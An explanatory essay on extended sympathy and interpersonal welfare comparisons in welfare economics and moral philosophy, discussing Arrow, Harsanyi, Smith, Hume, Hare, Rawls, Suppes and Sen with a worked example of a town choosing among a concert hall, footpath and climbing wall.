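# Extended sympathy and the impartial observer: comparing people's welfare by imagining oneself in their place

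## The problem of comparing two people's welfare

Extended sympathy is a method for comparing how well off different people are. Someone using it imagines being each of two people, with that person's situation and tastes, and asks which of them they would rather be. The economist Kenneth Arrow named the method. Another economist, John Harsanyi, used the same idea to argue that an impartial judge must rank policies by people's average utility. The subject belongs to welfare economics and to social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences or interests of a group's members into a single ranking of options.

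People often compare one another's welfare. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Officials deciding whom to help face a similar question. But many economists and philosophers have doubted that such comparisons mean anything, because each of us has direct access only to our own mind. This worry is about evidence, and a further difficulty would remain even for someone who knew everyone's preferences perfectly.

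### One ranking for each person

According to the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, a person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they prefer. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) describes the refinements this theory needs. Only self-regarding preferences count, since someone may want to give money to charity without being better off for doing so. The preferences must not be circular, as when a person prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream. They must also be the preferences the person would have with full information. A man who wants to leave home at six only because he has misjudged the trip to the station is not better off leaving at six.

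Even if all of this works, the theory supplies a separate ranking of possible states of the world for each person, with nothing to connect one person's ranking to another's. Comparing people is easier under other theories of welfare. A hedonist, who thinks welfare consists in pleasant experience, can look for similarities between brain states. Someone who thinks welfare consists in goods such as friendship and understanding can ask how much of them each person has.

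For example, a town has the money for one project: a concert hall (x), a footpath (y) or a climbing wall (z). Ana, a resident, likes the concert hall best, then the footpath, then the climbing wall. Her neighbour Ben has the opposite ranking.

The least controversial rule for such choices is the Pareto principle. In its weak form, one policy is better than another if everybody prefers it. In its strong form, one policy is better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Neither form ranks any two of the town's three projects, because Ana and Ben rank them in opposite orders.

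The town is not unusual. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow considered a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income could leave everybody better off. But many redistributions would do that, each better for some people than for others, so a society needs a further principle to choose among them. Arrow also saw no reason to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless the status quo has some special moral standing.

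The economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed getting round the problem by preferring x to y if the winners under x could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. But Tibor Scitovsky found that this test can favour x over y and y over x at the same time. Greaves and Lederman object that it still relies on a hidden comparison, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

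### Levels, units and gambles

A level comparison is a judgement about which of two people is better off. Greaves and Lederman's *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) gives the example that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. A unit comparison compares one person's gain with another's gain or loss. Someone who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region presumably thinks that the child gains far more than the donor loses.

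Moral theories differ in whether they need to compare people's levels of welfare or their gains and losses. A utilitarian, who ranks policies by the sum of everyone's utility, has to express gains and losses in a common unit but, as Harsanyi points out, need not know who is better off than whom. A theory that ranks policies by the position of the worst-off person has to compare levels but doesn't need a common unit. Harsanyi interprets the utility-based version of John Rawls's theory of justice this way.

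A similar distinction applies to a single person's utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The function is ordinal if only the order of the numbers means anything, in which case 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 describe Ana's view of the three projects equally well. It is cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also mean something.

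John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain cardinal utilities from a person's preferences between gambles. Those preferences have to satisfy four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state as follows, here put in terms of preference:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person finds at least one to be as good as the other.
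- Transitivity: someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if one gamble is better than another, it remains better after one mixes the same chance of some third gamble into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

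Together with the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, the axioms imply that any outcome between a person's best and worst is exactly as good for that person as one particular gamble between those two. The probability of the best outcome in that gamble can serve as the person's utility for the intermediate outcome. On Ana's scale, the concert hall, her favourite, is 1 and the climbing wall is 0. If she is indifferent between the footpath and a 1/6 chance of the concert hall, with the climbing wall otherwise, her utility for the footpath is 1/6. On Ben's scale, the climbing wall is 1 and the concert hall is 0. If he is indifferent between the footpath and a 3/7 chance of the climbing wall, with the concert hall otherwise, his utility for the footpath is 3/7.

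These von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities also give the right value for other gambles. If Ana faces a coin toss between the concert hall and the footpath, we can replace the footpath with a 1/6 chance of the hall, since she is indifferent between the two. Her total chance of the hall is then 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12, which is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, 1 and 1/6. In general, the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

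Gaps between the numbers have a meaning in behaviour as well. Ana's step from footpath to concert hall is larger than her step from climbing wall to footpath, and this amounts to saying that she would take a coin toss between the hall and the wall over a certain footpath. (Arrow and Rawls both denied that such facts matter morally, on the ground that they only reveal an attitude to gambling.)

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by the same positive constant and then add the same constant to each, the new numbers represent the same preferences between gambles. Only the relative spacing stays fixed, so the footpath's number is always one sixth of the way up from the climbing wall's to the concert hall's.

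### One table for two people

Now suppose an observer thinks about what each project would be like for each resident and puts all six results on one scale.

| | Concert hall (x) | Footpath (y) | Climbing wall (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Ana's row is her earlier scale multiplied by 6, plus 3, and Ben's is his multiplied by 7, plus 2. The table therefore preserves both residents' rankings of all gambles. It also includes comparisons between Ana's welfare and Ben's, which neither scale did. With the footpath, Ana (4) is a little worse off than Ben (5). If the town builds the climbing wall instead of the concert hall, Ana loses 6 and Ben gains 7.

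If we double Ana's numbers, to 18, 8 and 6, the footpath is still one sixth of the way from her worst option to her best, and she would make all the same choices. But she is now better off than Ben with the footpath, and in a switch from the hall to the wall she would lose 12 while he would gain 7. A town that added up gains and losses would therefore pick the hall, where before it would have picked the wall. If we instead add 2 to each of Ana's original numbers, making them 11, 6 and 5, she is again better off than Ben with the footpath, but her loss of 6 and his gain of 7 don't change, so a utilitarian can ignore where each person's zero lies.

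Running everyone's scale from 0 to 1 assumes that getting one's favourite project instead of one's least favourite is worth the same to Ana as to Ben. The hall and the wall would then tie, with a total of 1 each, but the assumption is itself a unit comparison and needs a defence like any other. The two residents' preferences about the town's projects don't single out the observer's table from its rivals, and later sections discuss what could justify the table's numbers.

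The problems of comparing levels and comparing units are connected. Harsanyi shows that anyone who accepts cardinal utility and compares levels is also committed to comparing units. If Ana's utilities stay at 9, 4 and 3, two level judgements are enough to fix all of Ben's. Suppose the observer judges that Ana with the concert hall is exactly as well off as Ben with the climbing wall, and that Ana with the climbing wall is exactly as well off as Ben facing a 1/7 chance of the wall and a 6/7 chance of the hall. The first judgement puts Ben's utility for the wall at 9. The second then puts his utility for the hall at 2, and his own attitude to gambles puts the footpath at 5. Someone who accepts only ordinal utility can compare levels without this consequence, but cannot consistently compare units.

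### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns a society that tries to do without such comparisons altogether. He looked for a rule that takes in each person's ranking of the options, and nothing else about their preferences, and returns a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions in what has become their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
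- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks two options depends on people's preferences between those two and not on where they place any third option.

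If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting can fail to produce an ordering. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rules that award points for each place on a voter's list avoid such cycles but violate independence, since a voter who moves B from second place to last can put A ahead of B in the overall ranking even though nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

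Arrow himself wrote that without comparisons of welfare between people, the only satisfactory methods of getting from individual tastes to social preferences, over a wide range of tastes, are "either imposed or dictatorial." Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if the rule may use each person's cardinal utilities but may not compare them between people. A town that has both residents' vNM scales but no common table is in this position.

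One can also avoid the impossibility by limiting the combinations of preferences that the rule has to handle, or by letting people grade the options instead of ranking them. But grading needs something like a shared standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people may differ widely in what they require for a "good", a closely related impossibility arises. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to avoid the impossibility is to let the rule use richer information about welfare, including comparisons between people.

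We can state precisely how much richer the information is. Write u(x, i) for the utility of person i in situation x. Arrow, in *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (2014), a Spanish translation of a 1978 paper, classifies information by which changes in these numbers must leave society's ranking the same. With ordinal utility and no comparisons between people, one may apply a different increasing function to each person's numbers. With comparable units, one may replace u(x, i) by aᵢ + b·u(x, i), where the constant aᵢ can vary from person to person but the positive multiplier b cannot. With only levels comparable, one may apply any increasing function, provided it is the same for everybody. Lowering both 9s in the town's table to 6 is a change of this last kind, and it preserves every comparison of levels. But it shrinks Ana's loss from getting the footpath instead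 of the concert hall from 5 to 2, so Ben's gain of 3 is now larger than her loss instead of smaller.

### Extended alternatives

Arrow and Harsanyi both addressed this problem by enlarging the set of things over which people have preferences. An extended alternative is a pair (x, i), which means being in situation x as person i, with i's tastes. An extended preference is a preference between two such pairs. For instance, the town's observer would rather be Ben with the footpath than Ana with the footpath, and would rather be either of them with the footpath than Ben with the concert hall.

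A single ranking of all six pairs already contains level comparisons. If the observer also ranks gambles over the pairs, in line with the four axioms, the vNM construction also applies across persons. On the table's numbers, the observer is indifferent between being Ana with the footpath and a gamble that offers a 2/7 chance of being Ana with the concert hall and a 5/7 chance of being Ben with it (2/7 × 9 + 5/7 × 2 = 4). Doubling Ana's row alone would break that equality. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, but the whole table now has a single zero and a single unit. Most versions of the method require the observer to follow each person's own preferences when comparing two situations for that person.

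Extended preferences appeal to defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory because, if ordinary preferences can settle which of two situations is better for one person, extended preferences at least have the right form to settle comparisons between two people. Greaves and Lederman grant this much but reject the programme on other grounds.

The idea developed in stages. In *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, Vickrey (1945) wanted to use people's reactions to risk to learn about the utility of income, and so about how to distribute it. His suggestion about impartial choice takes up one paragraph, according to *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001). Vickrey imagined someone choosing which economy to join with an equal chance of "landing in the shoes of each member of it". This person does not know what income they will receive, but keeps their own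 tastes. Harsanyi's first version, in 1953, was two pages long and did not clearly differ on this point. He made the decisive change in a footnote to his 1955 paper, where he required the chooser to take on the other person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" along with their circumstances.

In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow discussed extended sympathy as the judgement that one situation is better for one person than another situation is for someone else. He returned to it in a 1977 paper on what happens to his impossibility theorem when such judgements are available. Harsanyi published a fuller and more formal statement of his own argument the same year. By then they were using nearly the same apparatus for different purposes. Arrow thought extended preferences justified comparing only levels of welfare, while Harsanyi, who accepted cardinal utility, thought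 they justified comparing units of welfare as well.

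## Choosing the viewpoint: impartial spectators and ideal observers

Anyone who fills in a table like the town's has to decide what kind of judge to be. Harsanyi identified the moral point of view with that of a "sympathetic but impartial observer". As Mongin notes, Harsanyi cited Adam Smith for the idea, and in an earlier paper he had endorsed a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that moral rules must hold for everyone alike. But Smith had imagined his impartial judge two centuries earlier for a different purpose, and philosophers between Smith and Harsanyi changed that purpose again.

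### Whose feelings the spectator consults

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith starts from the fact that nobody feels another person's feelings directly. When we watch a man on the rack, we imagine ourselves in his place and feel a weaker copy of what we would feel there. Smith calls this sympathy, and he uses the word for sharing any feeling, including joy and resentment. We approve of someone's feeling if it matches what we feel when we imagine ourselves in their situation. If a man laments loudly over a loss that we imagine would hardly upset us, we think him weak.

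So a spectator of Smith's kind could decide that Ana cares too much about the concert hall. Harsanyi's observer has less freedom, because a rule known as the acceptance principle requires the observer to follow Ana's own ranking of her situations. The observer may judge Ana's loss to be smaller than Ben's gain, but can't decide that she would be better off with the footpath.

Smith knew that a spectator's feelings can differ from those of the person observed. Someone who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, but we pity him because we imagine being in his condition while somehow keeping our present judgement. We pity the dead because we imagine our own living minds inside their bodies, which Smith calls an illusion.

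In a later chapter, *Of Those Systems Which Deduce the Principle of Approbation from Self-Love*, Smith describes sympathy differently. He is answering philosophers who think that all moral feeling is ultimately selfish, and who might say that we grieve with others only because we picture their misfortune happening to us. Smith replies that when he condoles with a father who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really the father, rather than what he would suffer, with his own character and profession, if he had a son who died. "I not only change circumstances with you," he writes, "but I change persons and characters." A man can sympathise in this way with a woman in labour, although he can't imagine suffering her pains in his own person.

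These passages describe two ways for an observer to imagine being Ben with the footpath. The observer can imagine Ben's situation while keeping their own tastes, as Vickrey's chooser does, or take on Ben's tastes as well, as Harsanyi required from 1955. The two methods give opposite results for Smith's madman, whose condition is dreadful by our standards but cheerful by his own.

Mongin thinks a judge who keeps their own tastes isn't impartial enough to make a moral judgement. The judge should count their own interests exactly as much as somebody else's. An observer who loves music and keeps that taste would score the concert hall highly for Ben, who likes it least. This seems a good reason to prefer Harsanyi's instruction in the town's case. The madman's case is harder, because an observer who takes on his whole outlook no longer has grounds for thinking anything is wrong.

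### Correcting for nearness

Sympathy is also stronger towards people who are close to us. David Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, observes that we may feel more warmly towards a faithful servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, without concluding that the servant is more admirable. People could hardly discuss anyone's character if each spoke only from their own position, so they adopt a shared one, which Hume calls a general point of view, and consider how a person's character affects those who deal with him. Hume admits that taking this view often corrects our judgements without changing our feelings.

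In Part III of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith compares this kind of correction to judging sizes by eye. The mountains outside his window look smaller than the room he is writing in, and he can compare them fairly only by imagining himself at an equal distance from both. Similarly, a European who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified by the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save his finger. Smith attributes this horror to conscience, the impartial spectator within us, who reminds us that we are each only one of the multitude.

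To weigh our interests against another's, Smith says, we must look at both "from the place and with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either of us. Here Smith comes closest to comparing welfare between people, but he offers no scale on which the third person could measure the two interests. He uses the spectator mostly to judge conduct, including one's own. To judge my own conduct, Smith writes, I divide myself into two people, one who acts and one who examines what the other has done.

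### Ideal observers and moral thinkers

The American philosopher Roderick Firth set stricter requirements for the judge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine them all. He or she is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because it would be circular to define rightness by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right.

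Jason Kawall stresses that on theories of this kind, an act is right because ideal observers would favour it; they don't merely detect a rightness that was already there. He adds that philosophers have often read Hume and Smith as holding such a theory, although both spent much of their effort explaining how real people come to approve and disapprove. The same choice arises for comparisons of welfare. Suppose Ben is better off than Ana with the footpath because an ideal observer would rather be Ben. Then the observer can't be mistaken about who is better off, since there is no separate fact to get wrong.

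R. M. Hare, a British philosopher, described a moral thinker who takes on everyone's preferences in turn. His argument, set out most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), starts from the claim that moral judgements apply to all similar cases. If I say that I ought to do something to you, I must accept that someone ought to do it to me if I were in your position with your preferences. Hare also claims that I can't fully know what your position is like unless I now form a preference, as strong as yours, about what should happen to me if I were in it. Once I have done this for everybody, I hold copies of all their preferences alongside my own, and I choose among them as I would among my own competing wishes.

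Hare's example is a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The owner would slightly prefer that nobody move it. A driver who fully imagines being the owner acquires that slight preference too, finds that the wish to park is stronger, and moves the bicycle. But knowing what another person wants may not make us want the same for ourselves in that person's place. A doctor may understand exactly how badly an addict craves a drug, yet not now want to be given it if she herself became addicted.

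| Judge | What the judge knows | Whose tastes count | What makes the judge impartial | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's spectator | The situation behind a feeling or act | The spectator's own or, in the later chapter, the other person's | Taking the place of an unconnected third person | Approval or disapproval of feelings and conduct |
| Hume's general point of view | A person's character and its usual effects | Those of the people the character affects | Setting aside nearness and private interest | Approval or disapproval of character |
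| Firth's ideal observer | Every non-moral fact | The observer's own, without attachments to particular people | Having no stake and no partial feelings | A moral fact |
| Hare's moral thinker | Everyone's situation and preferences | Everyone's | Giving equal preferences equal weight | A judgement about what to do |
| Harsanyi's observer | Everyone's situation and tastes, but not which person the observer will be | Those of the person in each position | Ignorance of identity, with an equal chance of being anyone | A ranking of policies |

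Hare's thinker is the closest to Harsanyi's observer. Suppose Ana follows Hare's method, knowing that she is Ana and that a climbing wall would leave her 6 worse off than the concert hall. She takes on Ben's preference at full strength, finds that his gain of 7 is larger, and concludes that the town should build the wall. Harsanyi's observer also prefers the wall, but does so because the observer does not know whether to expect Ana's life or Ben's. Both methods rely on a common unit for Ana's and Ben's preferences, which Smith, Hume and Firth did not need for the verdicts they wanted.

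### Sympathy and empathy

Harsanyi called his observer sympathetic, and Arrow wrote of "extended sympathy", but neither was mainly concerned with fellow-feeling. Fontaine (1997), in *Identification and Economic Behavior*, distinguishes two uses of "sympathy" in modern economics. Amartya Sen used it for cases in which concern for others directly affects a person's own welfare. Welfare economists also use it for comparisons like Arrow's.

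Mongin uses "sympathy" only in Sen's sense and calls the ability to understand another person "empathy". People can empathize by mentally swapping places with the other person or by working out from general psychology what that person must want. Empathy requires interest in the other person but not goodwill. A historian can use it to explain a tyrant's actions, and swindlers presumably rely heavily on it.

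By this standard Harsanyi's observer is an extreme case of empathy. The observer decides whether it is better to be rich with expensive tastes or poorer with cheap ones by reasoning from psychological laws, and need not feel anything. Mongin finds only one trace of sympathy in the theory, the acceptance principle, because it makes the observer's preferences agree with those of the person observed. An observer could therefore understand Ana and Ben completely without caring what happens to either, so something else in the theory must give the observer a reason to take their interests into account.

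Smith thought that as we imagine another's agonies and make them our own, they begin to affect us. Fontaine (2000), in *Making use of the past*, credits him with the idea that sympathy can grow out of empathy, and says that economists who theorise about altruism have overlooked it. If Smith is right, understanding others and being concerned for them often go together in practice, but it would still be a mistake to infer one from the other.

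### Ignorance and equal treatment

The word "impartial" is no clearer than "sympathetic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. Being impartial means choosing between job candidates on merit, but caring for all her children equally, regardless of merit.

Mongin finds a similar ambiguity in discussions of Harsanyi. Impartiality in general means disregarding what is irrelevant to a case. Vickrey and Harsanyi treated disregarding as not knowing, so for them a judgement is impartial if somebody would make it without knowing which position they will occupy. Their commentators usually also assume the everyday notion of impartiality, which is treating people equally. Hare's thinker is impartial in this everyday sense and does not need to be ignorant of anything.

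Ignorance doesn't guarantee equal treatment. An observer who doesn't know whether they will be Ana or Ben might still think one more likely than the other. With equal chances, the climbing wall is worth 6 on average and the concert hall 5.5. If the observer thinks there is a 60% chance of being Ana, the hall is worth 6.2 (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2) and the wall only 5.4. Ana's interests now count for more than Ben's, although the observer is just as ignorant as before. (Rawls objected that nothing in the observer's situation supports equal probabilities.)

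One could insist on equal chances because everyone deserves equal treatment. Mongin accepts that ideal but thinks that relying on it here spoils the argument. Harsanyi's theorem is interesting because it seems to derive the utilitarian formula from a modest idea about impartiality, and anyone who starts from equal treatment has already assumed the formula's equal weights. Mongin therefore prefers to start from ignorance alone, even though this usually leads to unequal weights. Even if one doesn't share that preference, he seems right that ignorance alone doesn't justify equal chances and that defending them requires a further argument about probability or ethics.

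Ignorance doesn't have to involve a definite probability either. *The ignorant observer* extends Harsanyi's theorem by representing ignorance as the set of all possible probability distributions over the people one might be. Under the paper's most restrictive conditions, the observer ranks policies by a weighted average of mean utility and the worst-off person's utility. If both count equally, the town should build the climbing wall, which scores 4.5 against 4.25 for the footpath. If the worst-off person's utility gets three quarters of the weight, the footpath scores higher, with 4.125 against 3.75. The paper concludes that we can't choose between Harsanyi and Rawls just by requiring impartiality.

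### Merging many people into one

Rawls's best-known complaint about sympathetic spectators is that they treat many people as one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he points out that a sensible person will often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which is reasonable because the same person gets both. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society. Rawls thinks the sympathetic spectator makes this look natural, because the spectator experiences everyone's desires as if they were his own and then balances them as one person would. Utilitarianism, he says, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If the town builds the wall instead of the hall, a spectator who had taken on both residents' interests would gain 1 overall, but Ana would lose 6 and get nothing back.

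Rawls objected to the impartial spectator only when the spectator's approval depends on adding up the satisfactions he has shared through sympathy. He allowed that a spectator who is merely rational, informed and impartial might approve of Rawls's own principles of justice, including the difference principle, which favours the worst off.

Smith's spectator doesn't add in this way. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the judge within us tells us to give up our own greatest interests for the still greater interests of others, but also forbids a poor man to steal from a rich one, even if the poor man would gain far more than the rich man would lose. Someone who only totalled gains and losses would have no reason to treat these cases differently. But Smith's rule is about harming others for one's own benefit, so it leaves open whether an official with nothing to gain may impose a loss on Ana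 for Ben's sake.

Hare replied to Rawls that being equally concerned for everyone means seeking everyone's good equally, and so giving the same weight to the same interests. A utilitarian can do this while fully aware that Ana and Ben are different people, which answers the charge of confusing them. But Hare's reply doesn't explain why a benefit to Ben should make up for a loss to Ana, and Rawls's followers can say that equal concern requires attention to how benefits are shared out.

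In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned Rawls's contrast between compensation within a life and trade-offs between lives. If a person's survival over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, then the unity of a life is less deep than we tend to assume, and so is the difference between the two cases. But Parfit saw that this view could also lead away from utilitarianism, because someone who accepts it might start to worry about fairness between the stages of one person's life.

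Harsanyi can reply that his observer expects to be one person, without knowing which, rather than to live everybody's life at once. Rawls treated this kind of choice separately from the sympathetic spectator's. Still, Harsanyi's observer weighs Ana's loss against Ben's gain as if they were two possible futures for the same person, and nobody in the town faces that gamble. If the town builds the wall, Ana is certain to be the one who loses, so much of Rawls's objection still applies.

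The complaint is about how a judge uses comparisons of welfare, so someone who accepts it can still make them. Ben's welfare with the concert hall is the lowest in the table for any person under any project. A resident could count that against the hall without adding one person's gains to another's losses.

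## Describing the positions to be compared

Writers have disagreed about how much of Ben a pair such as (x, Ben) includes. It might include only his income or the goods he gets, or it might also include his tastes, or the upbringing and other causes that gave him those tastes. The choice can reverse the observer's verdict even when the facts about the town stay the same.

### Income and goods

Vickrey's observer imagines only a change of income. In a 1960 version of the idea, a prospective immigrant compares several communities without knowing what income they would have in each. Mongin shows that this leads to a utilitarian formula only if everybody has the same preferences between gambles over income. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that people's attitudes to risk vary, and Mongin adds that there seems to be no reason why they shouldn't.

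The assumption is easy to overlook when the only question is how to divide money. If an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they already have, and everyone has the same utility function, then equal incomes give the highest total utility whatever that function is, so it hardly matters whose tastes the observer uses. Mongin calls this a highly particular case, and the town's choice falls outside it. Suppose that Ana and Ben have equal incomes and live equally close to the site. If positions are described only by income and goods, (x, Ana) and (x, Ben) are the same position, because both have the same income and a concert hall nearby. The observer then has no comparison between people to make, and picks the project that he or she would personally enjoy most.

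Goods are at least easier to observe than tastes, and some theories of justice deliberately compare people by their goods. Arrow points out that Rawls judged distributions by "primary goods", which people can use whatever their aims, rather than by utility. But this compares Ana's and Ben's resources instead of how well off they are by their own standards.

### Suppes's grading principle

The philosopher Patrick Suppes allowed a position to include any kind of consequence, but still had the observer judge it by the observer's own tastes. In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (Suppes 1966), each of two people makes a single ranking of everything that might happen to either of them. For example, a man should judge it better for an equally prosperous neighbour to receive a thousand dollars than for himself to receive fifty. To treat both people alike, the man imagines the two of them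 changing places, though Suppes states explicitly that they don't exchange personal attributes.

Write x₁ and x₂ for what policy x gives the first and second person, and R for "at least as good as" on the judge's list. Policy x is more just than policy y, in that judge's view, if one of these conditions holds:

- x₁ R y₁ and x₂ R y₂, and at least one of these comparisons is strict.
- x₁ R y₂ and x₂ R y₁, and at least one of these comparisons is strict.

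In practice, one can sort each policy's positions from best to worst and compare them place by place. Suppes used "grading principle" for any strict partial ordering of consequences, but the name now refers to this one. He proved that it is transitive and asymmetric, so two policies can't each be more just than the other. It requires comparisons of levels but not of units.

We can apply the principle to the observer's table for the town, which already uses each resident's own tastes. Sorted, the climbing wall gives (9, 3) and the concert hall (9, 2), so the wall is more just. The Pareto principle could not rank them, since Ana prefers the hall and Ben prefers the wall. Here the wall ranks higher because Ana with the wall (3) is better off than Ben with the hall (2). A utilitarian would also choose the wall, as would a follower of leximin, which compares the worst-off people first.

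The footpath gives (5, 4). Its better position is worse than the hall's, but its worse position is better than the hall's, so the principle does not rank the two. For the same reason, it does not rank the wall against the footpath. Suppes was aware of such gaps. He imagined an arbitrator who ranks a trip to Hawaii first, then Florida, New York and Chicago. That ranking doesn't settle whether to send one person to Hawaii and the other to Chicago, or one to New York and the other to Florida. He also described a game in which a rule of conduct based on his principle gave one player the best item on the list and the other the worst, although he thought a middling result for both would be fairer.

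A more serious problem than these gaps arises if Ana follows Suppes's instruction and judges both positions by her own tastes. She then scores the hall (9, 9), the footpath (4, 4) and the wall (3, 3), and concludes that her favourite project is the most just, while Ben concludes the same about his.

### Pork and beef

A sharper example comes from Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (2017, original text 1970). A devout Muslim is willing to eat beef but not pork, and a devout Hindu pork but not beef. Under the first plan, the cook serves pork to the Muslim and beef to the Hindu, and gives each of them some fruit. Under the second, the Muslim gets beef and the Hindu gets pork, but neither gets fruit. Both like fruit, but not enough to make up for a forbidden meal, so both prefer the second plan.

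Suppose each diner scores a permitted meal with fruit 4, a permitted meal without fruit 3, a forbidden meal with fruit 2 and a forbidden meal without fruit 1. Judging the first plan by his own tastes, the Muslim gives his own pork and fruit 2 and the Hindu's beef and fruit, which he would gladly eat, 4. Under the second plan, he gives his own beef 3 and the Hindu's pork 1. The sorted scores are (4, 2) for the first plan and (3, 1) for the second, so he has to call the first plan more just. The Hindu reaches the same conclusion by the same steps.

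| Tastes used to score the meals | First plan: Muslim's meal, Hindu's meal | Second plan: Muslim's meal, Hindu's meal |
|---|---|---|
| The Muslim's for both | 2, 4 | 3, 1 |
| The Hindu's for both | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Each diner's own | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

So both diners judge the first plan more just, and both would be worse off under it. Both apply the principle correctly, but each thinks the other is enjoying a meal that the other in fact finds repugnant. Suppes accepted that his theory works only if people's rankings already satisfy some standard of justice, but said he had no interesting formal standard to propose.

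### The other person's tastes

Arrow (1963) discussed extended sympathy in a commentary he added to the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He included the traits that make someone the person they are in what the observer compares, and treated a person's skills and aptitudes the same way as their wealth. In his later paper, he argued that a judgement of extended sympathy can be understood as a hypothetical choice between two positions.

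Harsanyi had already told his observer in 1955 to take on the other person's tastes. In an essay included in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he later warned against judging a devoted fish eater's dinner by one's own dislike of seafood. He thought sensible people seldom make so obvious a mistake but do make subtler ones of the same kind. If a position includes the person's tastes, the observer in Sen's example has a harder task than deciding which meat tastes better. As Mongin explains, the observer has to compare breaking Hindu law as a believing Hindu with breaking Muslim law as a believing Muslim.

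A rule that Sen calls the identity axiom and Harsanyi calls the acceptance principle repairs Suppes's principle. The observer must rank (x, i) at least as high as (y, i) exactly when person i finds x at least as good as y. The third row of the table follows this rule. If everyone prefers one plan to another, each person's position is better under the preferred plan, so the grading principle can no longer favour the other.

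The rule has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one, which is how Mongin formalises Harsanyi's principle, restricts only comparisons between two situations for the same person. An observer could satisfy it by recording Ben's choices, without imagining his life. Mongin points out that recording choices wouldn't help the observer compare Ben's position with Ana's, since nobody ever chooses between them.

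The weak form leaves the observer a lot of freedom. Suppose an observer who thinks little of a life without music halves all Ben's numbers, to 1 for the hall, 2.5 for the footpath and 4.5 for the wall. Like doubling Ana's numbers, this preserves each resident's own preferences but makes a utilitarian switch from the wall to the hall. The grading principle ranked the wall above the hall before this change, but can no longer rank the two.

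Sen called the rule "identity", which suggests the strong form, in which the observer takes on the other person's tastes in every comparison, including comparisons between people. The music lover could not mark Ben down just for having different tastes. But the strong form doesn't determine what Ben's numbers should be instead, because Ben's tastes are about footpaths and climbing walls, not about how his life compares with Ana's.

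### The causes of tastes

In 1977 Harsanyi suggested another way of describing positions. He distinguished a person's attitudes from the objective causes that explain them, and included the causes in the position. The observer then compares being in situation x, under the influences that shaped Ana's preferences, with being in situation y, under the influences that shaped Ben's. Mongin illustrates the distinction with a person's degree of caution about gambles, which is a property of their preferences and may be partly caused by their wealth.

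Harsanyi hoped that this description would make all well-informed observers agree. On Mongin's reading, the description assumes that Ben could have had other preferences and still been Ben, and that Ana could have been exposed to the same influences as Ben and still been Ana.

The acceptance principle is still needed under this description. Mongin stresses that an observer can imagine being under the influences that shaped Ben and still rank the projects differently from Ben without breaking any rule of logic. Harsanyi has to stipulate the principle, and he does so because he holds that a person's own preferences should be the basic criterion of what is good for that person.

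### Preferences the observer might not accept

Like other defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory, Harsanyi thought an observer should set aside mistaken preferences. In the 1982 essay he required full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses the term "informed preferences" for what a person would want under these conditions. He thought that knowing someone's informed preferences rarely justified forcing the better choice on them.

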